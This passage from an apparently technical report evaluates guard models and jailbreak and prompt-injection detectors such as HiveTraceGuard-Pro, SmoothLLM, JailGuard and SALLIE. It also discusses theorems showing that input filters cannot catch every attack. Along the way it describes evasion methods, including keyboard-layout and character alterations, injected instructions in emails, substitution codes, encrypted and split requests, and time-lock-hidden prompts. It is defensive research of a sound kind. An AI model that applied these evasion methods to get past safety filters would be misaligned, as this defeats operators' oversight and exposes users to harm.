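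On the developers' own test, the largest model, in its slower reasoning mode, had 98.6% recall and 95.3% precision. On the requests adapted from outside collections, recall was almost the same at 97.6%, but precision fell to 85.8%. Given the number of harmless requests in each test, those figures imply false positive rates of about 4% and 33%. The harmless requests in the outside test also come from security benchmarks, so they are probably harder to classify than ordinary traffic. Even so, the model recognised unfamiliar attacks much more reliably than unfamiliar harmless text. The developers compared several versions of their training data but did not test one without the pairs, so it is unclear how much the pairs help.

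### One guard model and eight alterations

HiveTraceLab, which develops a guard model mainly for Russian, has published the errors on harmful and harmless text for each type of alteration. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) trained a small model with 0.6 billion parameters on 464,092 examples in Russian and English. These include 38,729 copies of harmful and harmless examples, each altered by a program in one of eight ways and given the same label as the original.

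The researchers also tested the model on eight alterations, five of which were in the training data.

| Form of the request | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests missed | Altered copies in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.6% | 4.1% | Not applicable |
| All lower case | 3.3% | 4.6% | None |
| All capitals | 17.3% | 7.0% | None |
| Random capitals | 19.3% | 13.6% | 6,163 |
| Symbols inserted | 8.4% | 9.9% | 6,474 |
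| Characters replaced with symbols | 12.7% | 12.2% | 6,299 |
| Russian in Latin letters | 13.1% | 8.1% | 3,566 |
| Wrong keyboard layout | 26.2% | 12.5% | 3,548 |
| Informal rewriting | 10.7% | 30.7% | None |

The other three alterations in training were invisible characters, digits in place of letters, and phonetic spelling, and the test doesn't cover them.

Text typed in the wrong keyboard layout produced the most false alarms. People who type in Russian often forget to switch their keyboard from English, which turns "привет" ("hello") into "ghbdtn". The model flagged about a quarter of the harmless requests that contained this mistake.

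However, the increase from 1.6% to 26.2% overstates the effect of the layout. The first row covers 4,234 harmless requests, while each of the other rows covers about 450 that share a topic with a harmful request, such as the history of fascism. Those are harder to classify, and the model flagged 5.3% of them before any alteration. The wrong layout therefore multiplied false alarms by about five rather than sixteen.

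Training on both kinds of altered text didn't remove the trade-off between the two errors. The researchers tried six rounds of added data and one change to the training objective, but versions that caught more of the altered harmful requests still tended to flag more of the altered harmless ones. All of these versions were the same small size, so a larger model might have done better. A comparison with other guard models gives some support for this. Over all the altered requests, HiveTraceGuard-Pro flagged 13% of the harmless ones and missed 13% of the harmful ones. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, which is about 13 times as large, flagged 5% and missed 15%, but it took 153 milliseconds per request, compared with 14 for HiveTraceGuard-Pro.

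HiveTraceLab wrote the main Russian test sets and used them to choose between versions of the model, so the results are probably somewhat inflated. Two of the 34 other guard models have a higher overall score when the comparison includes the company's own tests, and four do on the public tests alone. Across the full suite of tests, the model flagged 26.8% of harmless texts and missed 15.6% of harmful ones. The researchers also held back a set of 156 Russian attacks until the model was final. The model missed 9% of them, but the set has no harmless requests, so it can't be used to measure false alarms.

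### Alterations absent from training

Augmentation is most useful if a model trained on some alterations can also handle others. The HiveTraceLab results are mixed on this. The model missed few harmful requests written entirely in lower case or capitals, although it had no training copies in either form. Both are close to the random capitals it did train on. It missed 30.7% of the harmful requests that were rewritten informally, more than in any other row. Informal rewriting changes the words themselves, which none of the eight training alterations does in the same way.

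Earlier versions of the model handled unfamiliar keyboard layouts poorly. When Oblakov and colleagues removed the wrong-layout examples from the training data, the model missed 62.6% of harmful wrong-layout requests, up from 35.7%. Training on the other alterations had not taught it to recognise wrong-layout text.

The training data for another early version included text typed in the wrong keyboard layout, but it converted five Russian letters to punctuation marks, while the test left those letters unchanged. That version missed 67.5% of the harmful requests typed in the wrong layout. The researchers then made the training data match the test and rebalanced the altered examples, and the final model missed 12.5%. The versions differ in other ways too, so the mismatch may not explain the whole gap. Those five letters share their keys with punctuation marks on a standard Russian keyboard, so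 the original training data was closer to real typing than the test was. Part of the improvement may therefore come from fitting a quirk of the test.

Pinneri and Louizos tested unfamiliar kinds of rewording by converting texts to four styles, including legal language and pirate talk. Their training reduced verdict flips on confidently unsafe texts in all six guard models. On confidently safe texts, it reduced flips in three models and increased them in the other three. The larger Granite model's flip rate on confidently safe texts rose from 18.9% to 26.9%. Before training, the same model had flipped on only 0.06% of confidently safe texts with ordinary paraphrases, so a low flip rate on one kind of rewording doesn't guarantee a low rate on another.

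Bassani and Sanchez found that some guard models that had resisted a published attack did much worse after the researchers reworded it, and they warn against treating good results on known attacks as evidence of general robustness. A more informative test would exclude a whole family of alterations, such as paraphrase, from training and measure how often the classifier misses harmful text and flags harmless text altered in that way. It would also have to include adaptive attackers, whom Oblakov and colleagues' figures don't cover because they fixed all their alterations in advance.

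## Detecting attacks by changing the input and comparing the answers

Besides classifying a request by its text, a filter can change the request slightly and check whether the target model's answer changes too. This assumes that small changes break crafted attacks but not ordinary requests. An attacker may have revised a message dozens of times until it worked, so the message may work only in that exact form. An ordinary question such as "Has my parcel left the depot?" gets much the same answer with a letter missing.

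The test doesn't depend on the topic, so it can also detect prompt injections that ask for something harmless. Suppose the delivery firm's assistant summarises incoming emails, and one email contains an instruction to write a poem instead. A guard model that checks for harmful content would normally miss this, because a poem is harmless. But if the assistant summarises some perturbed copies of the email and writes a poem in response to others, the email probably contains a competing instruction.

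### SmoothLLM and the majority vote

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) was the forerunner of these detectors. Many attacks at the time added a string of meaningless characters to a harmful request. A program found each string by trial and error, typically with about 256,000 queries to a model. Changing 10% of the string's characters could cut the attack's success rate to below 1%.

SmoothLLM makes N copies of the whole message, randomly changes a small share of the characters in each, and sends them all to the target model. A program then checks whether each answer is a jailbreak, usually by looking for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". The user receives one of the answers that match the majority result.

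If each copy independently defeats the attack with probability α, the probability that at least half of them do is

Σ C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N − t), for t from N/2 to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies and an α of 0.8, the defence works 99.4% of the time. With an α of 0.3, it works only 15% of the time, half as often as a single copy would. Voting therefore helps against fragile attacks and makes things worse against sturdy ones.

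To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that the string is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails if at least k of the string's characters change and works otherwise. Their mathematical guarantee holds only for attacks that contain such a string.

SmoothLLM cut the success rate of these attacks on Vicuna, a small open model, from 98% to 13.9% with two copies and to below 1% with more than six. Attacks that another language model had written in fluent sentences were harder to stop. SmoothLLM only halved their success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, though it cut the rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5.

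Perturbation also makes ordinary answers worse. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, the accuracy of Llama 2, another open model, fell from 76.7% to 70.3% on a test of everyday physical reasoning. Robey and colleagues describe a variant that avoids this loss by returning the answer to the original message whenever at least one copy fails to produce a jailbreak. They report similar protection. This is puzzling, because the variant would also return the original, harmful answer if an attack failed on even one copy.

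### How JailGuard compares answers

SmoothLLM would probably miss the poem, since neither a poem nor a summary contains a refusal. JailGuard, which Zhang and colleagues first posted in 2023 and published in a journal in 2025, compares the answers with each other instead. It works as follows:

1. Make eight perturbed copies of the message.
2. Send each copy to the target model and collect the answers.
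3. Convert each answer into an embedding by averaging the embeddings of its words.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity of every pair of answers and put the results in an 8-by-8 table. Each answer has a similarity of 1 with itself.
5. Divide each row by its total, so that its entries add up to 1 like a set of probabilities.
6. Measure how much each row differs from every other row, and flag the message if any difference is 0.02 or more. For images, the threshold is 0.025.

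The measure in the last step is Kullback-Leibler divergence. For two rows P and Q, it is

D(P‖Q) = P₁ × ln(P₁/Q₁) + P₂ × ln(P₂/Q₂) + … + Pₙ × ln(Pₙ/Qₙ)

It is zero if the rows are identical and grows as they become more different. Swapping P and Q usually changes the result, so JailGuard calculates it in both orders.

To illustrate the calculation with just three answers, suppose two copies of the email produce poems with a similarity of 0.95, and the third produces a summary with a similarity of 0.3 to each poem.

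| Answer | Similarity to poem A, poem B and the summary | Row total | Row after division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poem A | 1, 0.95, 0.3 | 2.25 | 0.444, 0.422, 0.133 |
| Poem B | 0.95, 1, 0.3 | 2.25 | 0.422, 0.444, 0.133 |
| Summary | 0.3, 0.3, 1 | 1.60 | 0.188, 0.188, 0.625 |

With the summary's row as P and poem A's row as Q, the divergence is

0.188 × ln(0.188/0.444) + 0.188 × ln(0.188/0.422) + 0.625 × ln(0.625/0.133) ≈ 0.65

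The other direction gives 0.52. Both are far above 0.02, so JailGuard flags the email. If all three answers were summaries, with similarities of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.98, the largest divergence would be about 0.0003 and the email would pass.

One unusual answer is enough to trigger the filter. If seven of eight answers are identical, the eighth triggers it once its similarity to the others falls to about 0.75. SmoothLLM takes a majority vote, so the seven would outvote the one. Zhang and colleagues give an example of a jailbreak that got past SmoothLLM because only one of its eight copies led to a refusal.

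If the model refuses every copy, the answers are alike and the divergence is close to zero. JailGuard therefore flags any message whose answers all contain refusal phrases. This seldom inconveniences users, because the model would probably have refused the original message too.

There is no such rule for an attack that works on every copy, so the eight harmful answers may be similar enough to pass. Averaging word embeddings also discards word order, so "The van left before the parcel arrived" and "The parcel left before the van arrived" count as identical. This matters little when an attack changes the whole subject of an answer, but an injection that only swaps two names in a summary could go unnoticed.

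### Choosing the perturbations

JailGuard has eight mutators for text and ten for images. Some of the text mutators replace, insert or delete characters, or add punctuation. One swaps words for synonyms, and another translates the message into a random language and back. The image mutators flip, rotate, crop or blur a picture, cover a small patch of it, or change its colours.

The mutators that randomly insert, replace or delete characters act on each character with a probability of only 0.5%, or about five times in a message of 1,000 characters. The parcel question has 29 characters, so about 86% of its copies would be unchanged. For a message that short, the filter mostly measures how much the model's answers vary when the input stays the same.

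Two targeted mutators perturb some sentences more than others. Zhang and colleagues noticed that many long attacks set up a role-play and keep repeating the character's name and instructions. Each mutator therefore counts how often each word occurs in the message, scores each sentence by adding up the counts of its words, and perturbs the three highest-scoring sentences five times as heavily as the rest. Because the score is a sum, long sentences also tend to score highly. Targeted insertion was 84.73% accurate on text, compared with 81.31% for random insertion.

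No single mutator worked best on every attack, so JailGuard picks one at random for each copy. For text, it uses targeted insertion 52% of the time, and punctuation and translation 24% of the time each. The researchers used an optimisation program to choose this mixture on 70% of the test data, and also set the threshold on a 70% sample. The main results cover the whole dataset, including the part used for tuning, so they are probably somewhat too high.

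### Results on 11,000 inputs

Zhang and colleagues tested the dataset's 10,000 texts with GPT-3.5 and its 1,000 image inputs with MiniGPT-4, a small open model. Attacks of 15 types make up 40% of the dataset. The researchers kept only attacks that had worked on the target model.

The table compares JailGuard with other methods on text. The last column gives published figures where they exist and otherwise values calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

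| Detector | Accuracy | Attacks caught | Harmless texts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailGuard, combined mutators | 86.14% | 86.10% | 86.17% |
| JailGuard, targeted insertion only | 84.73% | 79.15% | 88.45% |
| SmoothLLM, best version | 74.33% | 44.98% | 93.90% |
| GPT-3.5, asked whether the text is an attack | 72.55% | 87.78% | 62.40% |
| Perplexity filter | 43.23% | 99.43% | 5.77% |

A filter that flagged nothing would be 60% accurate on this dataset, so the perplexity filter did worse than no filter. The researchers had set its threshold using plain harmful requests, and almost all ordinary text scored above it.

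On images, JailGuard was 82.90% accurate and caught 88.25% of attacks, but it flagged about a fifth of the harmless inputs. The best alternative was 70.70% accurate and caught 34% of the attacks.

Comparing answers made more difference than the choice of mutators. When Zhang and colleagues kept JailGuard's perturbed copies but replaced the divergence test with a vote based on refusal phrases, recall on text fell from 86.10% to 41.80%. The vote especially missed prompt injections, because a model that follows one rarely refuses. When they kept the divergence test but used SmoothLLM's perturbations, recall was 83% to 87%, though accuracy was lower than with JailGuard's own mixture.

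JailGuard caught more than 70% of attacks in ten of the twelve text attack types. Synonym replacement alone caught 96.84% of one type, in which a language model repeatedly revises the prompt, and translation caught about 90% of attacks from human-written templates. But both methods changed ordinary messages too much and let through only 72.48% and 79.27% of harmless texts, respectively. The dataset is also uneven, with only two examples of one type because the other prompts of that type failed the researchers' check.

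Most of JailGuard's mistakes were on inputs that one of its three text mutators would have classified correctly by itself. Counting those as correct would raise accuracy to 95.89%, but an operator can't know in advance which mutator to trust. Many of the remaining missed attacks were requests for something only mildly harmful. The target model answered them like ordinary questions, so its answers stayed consistent.

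Using more copies caught more attacks. On a sample of 1,000 texts, recall rose from 66.25% with two copies to 100% with 32. But accuracy for most mutators peaked between 6 and 14 copies and then fell. A single divergent pair of answers is enough to flag a message, and the number of pairs grows from 28 with eight copies to 496 with 32, so harmless messages are more likely to be flagged. When Zhang and colleagues asked whether Antarctica is at the North or South Pole, most copies received nearly the same answer. With enough copies, a few received a correct answer in very different words, and the divergence reached 0.11.

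Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how the targeted mutators choose sentences and tries to mislead them. On 200 attacks, detection fell from 90% to 84% with targeted replacement and from 84% to 82.5% with targeted insertion. With the random mutators, it fell by 1.5 to 2 percentage points on the same attacks. These results are reassuring about the sentence selection, but the attacker didn't try to write a message that works on every copy, and such a message would undermine the whole method.

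### False alarms and costs in ordinary traffic

The 10,000 texts include 4,000 attacks. JailGuard caught 86.10% of them, or 3,444. Its precision was 80.58%, so it must have flagged about 4,274 texts. It therefore wrongly flagged about 830 of the 6,000 harmless texts, a false positive rate of 13.8%.

Attacks are much rarer in most real services. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, the same filter would do the following with 100,000 requests:

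| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 86 |
| Harmless requests | 99,900 | About 13,800 |

Only about 0.6% of the flagged requests would be attacks. For half of those requests to be attacks at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to be below 0.09%, about 160 times lower than JailGuard's.

JailGuard also makes eight extra calls to the target model for every request. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a check takes one to two seconds if the operator runs the copies together, and costs about one cent at GPT-3.5's prices. Checking 100,000 requests would then cost about $1,000, or nearly $12 per attack caught. On MiniGPT-4, eight copies increased memory use by about a quarter. Zhang and colleagues suggest using four to six copies where resources are limited, although this reduces accuracy somewhat.

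An operator could save money by running JailGuard only on requests that a cheaper filter marks as suspicious. Suppose that filter forwards 1,000 of the 100,000 requests, including 90 of the 100 attacks. If JailGuard's error rates stayed the same, it would flag about 77 attacks and 126 harmless requests, so 38% of its flags would be correct. But its error rates might well be worse, because the forwarded requests would be harder to classify than average.

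If the target model can send emails or delete files, the operator also has to disable those actions while the model answers the copies, or the test could cause the damage it is meant to prevent.

### When the premise fails

Some harmless questions get different answers every time. Zhang and colleagues give the example of asking for names for a friendly group on Telegram, a messaging service. The model suggests new names for each altered copy of the request, so JailGuard flags it as an attack. They consider open-ended questions the main cause of JailGuard's false alarms. A detector could also send the unchanged message several times and subtract the normal variation between answers, but this would require even more calls to the model.

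Fluent attacks can withstand changes to the input as well as ordinary requests do. An attack that relies on a meaningless string fails when enough of the string changes, but a paraphrase expresses its request through the meaning of a whole sentence. For example, "Your order will be at the door around midday" would still be a delivery notice if it contained two typing errors.

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested six defences, including SmoothLLM, on jailbreaks written as ordinary text. The prompts came from public sources and were not designed to defeat any particular defence. In one case study, changing characters made the attacks succeed more often, and a perplexity filter caught none of them in 3,000 trials. But an apparent increase in successful attacks can be partly a measurement error. Robey and colleagues found that heavily perturbed prompts often made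 a model reply that the question made no sense, and that several judging programs counted such replies as jailbreaks.

Rewriting a message may work better than adding typing errors. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces SmoothLLM's random characters with changes that preserve meaning, such as paraphrases, summaries and translations. This does less damage to ordinary requests, and it can remove a disguise so that the target model recognises the request and refuses. But a model that would comply with a fluent request may also comply with a paraphrase of it. Rewriting usually needs a second language model, and *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) notes that this model adds computation and may itself need protection.

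Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* that attackers usually need many attempts to find a jailbreak that works, so working prompts must be rare and surrounded by similar prompts that the model refuses. To find those refusals, they add noise to the embedding of the last token rather than changing the words. They tried noise strengths from −30 to 30 in steps of 0.05. At least one strength made the model refuse each jailbreak they tested, but none made it refuse the harmless prompts.

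This is consistent with the results on fluent attacks, because a prompt can still work with typing errors in it but fail when noise is added directly to a token's embedding. But the argument from rarity is weaker for a prompt that works on the first attempt, and most of the attacks in this study came from programs that search for a working prompt.

The noise strengths that caused refusals were scattered among others that had no effect, so the detector has to search for one that works. It stops when the model refuses or after a fixed number of attempts. Harmless prompts, which make up most traffic, therefore require the most computation. Lin and colleagues measured false alarms on a collection of general instructions, so the rate might be higher for harmless questions that sound dangerous.

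### Independent comparisons

*Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested SmoothLLM and eight other defences against nine kinds of attack on Llama 3 8B, a small open model. SmoothLLM performed worst, with 30.3% of attacks succeeding on average, compared with 23.7% with no defence.

One attack that unfolds over several messages accounts for the whole increase in the average success rate. Its success rate rose from 22.7% to 89.3% with SmoothLLM, while the average for the other eight attacks fell slightly, from 23.8% to 23.0%. SmoothLLM was designed to stop attacks that use optimised strings, and it reduced their success rate from 13% to 2%, but it made little difference to most of the others. It also had one of the higher false positive rates in the comparison.

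Wang, Ji and colleagues used an adaptive attack that revises its messages based on the model's replies. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

*SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) compared JailGuard with its own detector, using Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the target model and keeping JailGuard's original thresholds. JailGuard caught 46% of the attacks, compared with more than 86% in the original study. It missed 12% of text jailbreaks and 80% of text prompt injections.

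The results might have been different if Azov and colleagues had tuned the thresholds for Gemini, as JailGuard's developers recommend. Some of the injections may also never have worked on Gemini. All the copies of such an injection would get similar, harmless answers, and the test would count each failed injection as a missed attack. The original study avoided this problem by including only successful attacks.

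### Reading the model's internal state instead

SALLIE, which Azov and colleagues at the software company Intuit first released in April 2026, runs the message through the target model once and records the last token's hidden state at each layer. These hidden states can reflect everything before that token. The method does not need perturbed copies of the message or answers from the model.

SALLIE then compares these hidden states with those from about 45,000 harmless examples and 20,000 attacks. This resembles searching a store of known attacks, except that the store also contains harmless messages and the comparison uses the target model's own representation of the text. At each layer, the program finds the most similar examples and calculates the share that are attacks. It averages these shares over a range of layers and flags the message if the average reaches a threshold.

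With Phi-3.5, a small model from Microsoft, SALLIE uses five neighbours, 16 layers and a threshold of 0.65 for text. Suppose all five neighbours are attacks at eight of the layers, and only one is an attack at the other eight. The average is (8 × 1 + 8 × 0.2)/16 = 0.6, which is below the threshold, so the message passes.

The table shows results from 1,559 attacks and 1,060 harmless inputs. Azov and colleagues also asked two general-purpose models directly whether each input was an attack.

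| Detector | Text jailbreaks missed | Text injections missed | Image jailbreaks missed | Image injections missed | Harmless texts flagged | Harmless images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailGuard | 12% | 80% | 61% | 44% | 8% | 13% |
| SALLIE with Phi-3.5 | 39% | 32% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 11% |
| SALLIE with Gemma 3 | 20% | 25% | 24% | 32% | 6% | 0% |
| SALLIE with SmolVLM2 | 30% | 76% | 100% | 59% | 0.2% | 0% |
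| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, asked directly | 4% | 8% | 38% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, asked directly | 7% | 1% | 33% | 23% | 0% | 0.2% |

For an operator, the most useful comparison is between JailGuard and the direct question to Gemini, because both used the same model. Asking Gemini once caught far more text attacks than JailGuard did by comparing eight answers, and it raised no false alarms on 600 harmless texts. JailGuard did better only on injections in images. In Zhang and colleagues' earlier test, asking GPT-3.5 produced so many false alarms that JailGuard looked clearly better. Newer models seem to have removed much of JailGuard's advantage, although the two studies used different attacks and instructions.

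SALLIE's main advantage is speed. It took 0.2 to 0.7 seconds to process a text of 1,000 tokens, depending on the model, while JailGuard took about 12.9 seconds on a typical input. The tests ran on different systems, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but reading a message once requires much less computation than writing eight answers.

With Phi-3.5, SALLIE also raised few false alarms on text. If one text in 1,000 were an attack, about 12% of SALLIE's flags would be correct, compared with 0.6% for JailGuard in the original study. SALLIE would miss about a third of the attacks.

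SALLIE's performance depends heavily on the model. It caught all 140 image injections from one collection with Phi-3.5 but none with Gemma 3. With SmolVLM2, it missed 65% of all attacks. Azov and colleagues chose every threshold to flag at most 0.1% of harmless inputs in a separate set of examples, but SALLIE with Gemma 3 flagged 6% of the harmless test texts. An operator would therefore have to check the threshold against the service's own traffic. The method also needs a model's hidden states, which companies that sell access to their models normally don't provide.

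*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) describes a method that uses a model's hidden states to decide which parts of the model to bypass while it answers. The method stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and left the answers to 94 of 100 harmless prompts intact. A garbled answer to a jailbreak counted as a success, so the method didn't always produce a proper refusal.

*SelfGuard* (2026), a detector for text and images, addresses false alarms on harmless inputs that resemble attacks. It flagged 6.9% of harmless role-play prompts, compared with 8.7% to 34.0% for three other detectors. It flagged 18.4% of harmless inputs containing alarming words, compared with 44.5% to 81.7% for the others.

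## What a filter cannot tell from the input alone

JailGuard and SALLIE run the target model before they reach a verdict. Most of the other filters described so far read only the request, and a general argument suggests that no such filter can catch every disguised request, however well its developers train it. It goes as follows:

1. A filter has to be cheaper to run than the model it protects.
2. Reading some content takes more work, or more context, than the filter has.
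3. Some harmful inputs therefore look harmless to the filter.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for the first premise. If a filter were as capable as the target model, an operator could drop the target model and have the filter answer the questions. The operator would also need to make the filter itself safe, which is the same problem again.

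For the second premise, suppose a customer of the delivery firm writes, "If the ten-millionth digit of pi is odd, tell me when my parcel arrives, and otherwise tell me when the van leaves." A filter that can't calculate the digit can't determine which notification the customer wants. Nor can it interpret "Do the same for the second address" without the earlier message that contained the addresses. In August 2026, *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (SC Media, 2026) and *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (Townsend, 2026) reported that encrypted instructions had got past safety checks that scan input as static text.

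The conclusion doesn't quite follow from these two premises. A filter that can't read a message can still block it for being unreadable, much as ClawGuard asks for approval when a command looks disguised. The question about pi is odd enough to flag. The conclusion follows only if some harmful messages are also both unreadable to the filter and similar to the messages harmless people send. Most of the disguises in this report meet only one of these conditions. Base64 may be unreadable to a filter, but it doesn't look like an ordinary message, such as a question about a parcel. A good enough guard model can read a paraphrase, even though it looks ordinary.

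### An argument from 2023

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) made an early version of this argument in *LLM Censorship*, part of which concerns requests that contain a computer program. Rice's theorem shows that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it behaves in a certain way. For example, a program might search for a number with some unusual property and print a delivery address only if it finds one. If nobody knows whether such a number exists, nobody can say whether the program will ever print the address. No filter could therefore correctly predict the behaviour of every program in every request.

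Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and accept requests of limited length. A filter also doesn't have to be right about every program, because it can block the ones it can't analyse, even though some of them will be harmless.

Their other result concerns a filter that reads only the model's answer. Suppose a customer and the firm's assistant agree that "It is raining in Leeds" will mean "Your parcel arrives at noon". If the filter's rules forbid giving out delivery times, they should also forbid the sentence about rain, because this customer learns the same thing from it. But the two could have given that meaning to any sentence. A filter that has no information about the agreement must therefore forbid every sentence or none.

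The proof assumes that the model can apply any reversible rule a user gives it, and that the filter can't find out which rule the user has. The second assumption is easier to challenge, because the user often has to explain the rule to the model in the conversation. A filter that reads the request along with the answer can use that explanation too. Glukhov and colleagues give no impossibility proof for filters that read requests.

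They also point out that a user can request harmless parts of something in separate conversations and combine them afterwards. A filter that judges one conversation at a time cannot rule this out, whether it reads the request, the answer or both. They recommend borrowing methods from computer security, such as limiting who has access and monitoring users. An operator could get a guarantee by allowing only answers from an approved list, but the model would then be much less useful.

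### A theorem about requests

Ball and colleagues prove a limit on filters that check prompts. Their result applies to any simple source of harmless prompts that is varied enough to produce a great many different ones. For each such source, there is a language model and a second source, about as quick to run as the first, whose prompts can make that model produce harmful output. No filter that runs significantly faster than the model can distinguish the two sources. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist.

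A filter that can't distinguish the two sources flags prompts from both at almost the same rate. If it flags 1% of the harmless prompts, it catches only about 1% of the harmful ones, and to catch 90% of the harmful ones it would have to block about 90% of the harmless ones. This fills the gap in the informal argument, because the harmful prompts look ordinary as well as being unreadable to the filter.

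A time-lock puzzle seals a message so that anyone can open it, but only after a set amount of computation. Extra computers don't speed this up, because each step needs the result of the one before. The best-known kind uses repeated squaring, in which the solver squares a number, divides by a fixed number n, keeps the remainder, and repeats this t times. If n is 77 and the solver starts with 2, the first four results are 4, 16, 25 and 9. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can use a shortcut to work out that the hundredth result is also 9. In a real puzzle, n is the product of two enormous prime numbers. The puzzle's maker knows them and can use the shortcut to make the puzzle quickly, while everyone else has to do all t steps. A model with time for t steps can therefore open a puzzle that is out of reach for a filter that has to finish much sooner.

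Ball and colleagues prove similar results for other filters. One of these results assumes that there are one-way functions, which are calculations that are easy to do and hard to reverse.

| What the filter does | Filters covered | The model | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks prompts | Much faster than the model | Specially built | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Blocks prompts | Any practical running time | Shares a secret with the attacker | One-way functions exist |
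| Blocks prompts | Any practical running time | Has a public key that the attacker uses | Public-key encryption exists |
| Rewrites prompts | Efficient filters that make limited edits | Specially built | A watermark can survive those edits |
| Reads the prompt and answer, and blocks answers | Any practical running time, even slower than the model | Specially built, with a specially defined standard of harm | Time-lock puzzles exist |

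Each of these theorems shows that there is a model that such filters can't make safe, but none shows that any commercial model is like this. Ball and colleagues accept that the model in their main theorem may behave in a contrived way, but argue that contrived weaknesses have become real before. In 2016, attackers stole more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that had once looked like a theoretical edge case. One such case doesn't show how often this happens. The results in the second and third rows also apply only to a model that cooperates with attackers. That is a more natural worry for a customer who buys access to a model that only the supplier can inspect than for a company that filters its own model.

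The last row matters most for what follows, because it covers filters that read the request and the answer together. But it applies only when an efficient filter can't recognise the harm even in the finished answer. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of customer. They note that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Instructions for making a dangerous chemical are probably closer to the easy case, since a person has to be able to follow them.

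### Whether the assumption still holds

The puzzle based on repeated squaring is secure only if nobody can find the two primes. A large enough quantum computer could find them, and recent AI research has made the puzzle's security less certain. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had helped find mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms, so outsiders can't determine whether the weaknesses affect repeated squaring. They said the newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected.

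Cryptographers have also built time-lock puzzles from a version of Learning With Errors, a problem about grids of points called lattices. In November, Anthropic shared a new quantum attack on some problems involving lattices with extra structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and that some of its other results strengthen the case for lattices without the extra structure.

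Neither announcement contains a published attack on time-lock puzzles, so the assumption stands for now, though repeated squaring is more in doubt than lattices. Part of the argument would hold even if the assumption failed, because Ball and colleagues can hide a single harmful prompt without any cryptographic assumption when the model and the attacker share a secret.

It is also hard to predict how long a puzzle will take to solve. *Scalable Time-Lock Puzzles* (2023) reports that one public puzzle, meant to last 35 years, was solved in 3.5 years on an ordinary processor and later in two months on specialised hardware. The solvers did the squarings faster than the designer had expected, without finding a shortcut. The theorem depends on a gap in computing power between filter and model, and a filter with the right hardware might close that gap for one kind of puzzle.

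### Disguise makes the answers worse

One reply to the impossibility argument is that a disguise makes the model less able to solve the attacker's problem, because the model also has to decode the request and often disguise its answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic measured this effect in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They gave Claude Opus 4 a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, GPQA Diamond, first plainly and then under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer.

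| Form of the question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Plain | 74.2% |
| First attack | 32.3% |
| Second attack | 49% |

Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half. Someone who gets past the filter with the first attack is therefore using a much weaker model, and may not be able to tell which of its answers are wrong.

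The difference between the two attacks is less reassuring, because Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find disguises that reduce a model's accuracy less than these do. The loss of accuracy may also shrink as models improve, much as newer models handle misspelt text better. Glukhov and colleagues noted in 2023 that models often make mistakes when they apply complicated rules to text, but that a model with a tool for running code could apply them exactly. A drop in accuracy on very hard questions also gives little protection against requests that a weaker model could answer.

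### Reading the request and answer together

The model's answer may also reveal content hidden in the request. When a request arrives in pieces, the model usually has to put them together to answer it, and the assembled request may then appear in the answer.

Anthropic's 2025 system already had a filter that read only the answer, along with a request filter trained on altered copies of many examples. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get past the request filter by splitting a request and past the answer filter by disguising the answer. Glukhov and colleagues had already described the second weakness. For example, a customer might write, "In this chat, call my parcel the cake and the depot the oven. Has the cake left the oven?" The assistant replies, "Yes, the cake left the oven at nine." A filter would need to read both messages to work out that a parcel left a depot, because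 the reply alone is a sentence about baking.

The exchange classifier is a guard model that reads both. It works as follows:

1. It reads the request by itself before the model answers, as an input filter does.
2. While the model writes, it reads each new batch of tokens together with the request and the answer so far. It saves its earlier computations, so it doesn't have to process the whole conversation again each time.
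3. If its score reaches the threshold at any point, the system blocks the rest of the answer.

Anthropic needed no special training method to filter whole exchanges. Its developers applied an input filter made by fine-tuning Claude Haiku 3.5. This took about 50% more compute than the older pair of filters, because that pair used a smaller model to check answers.

To compare the two designs, Anthropic paid people to attack them by looking for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer. They called a method universal if it did this for all eight.

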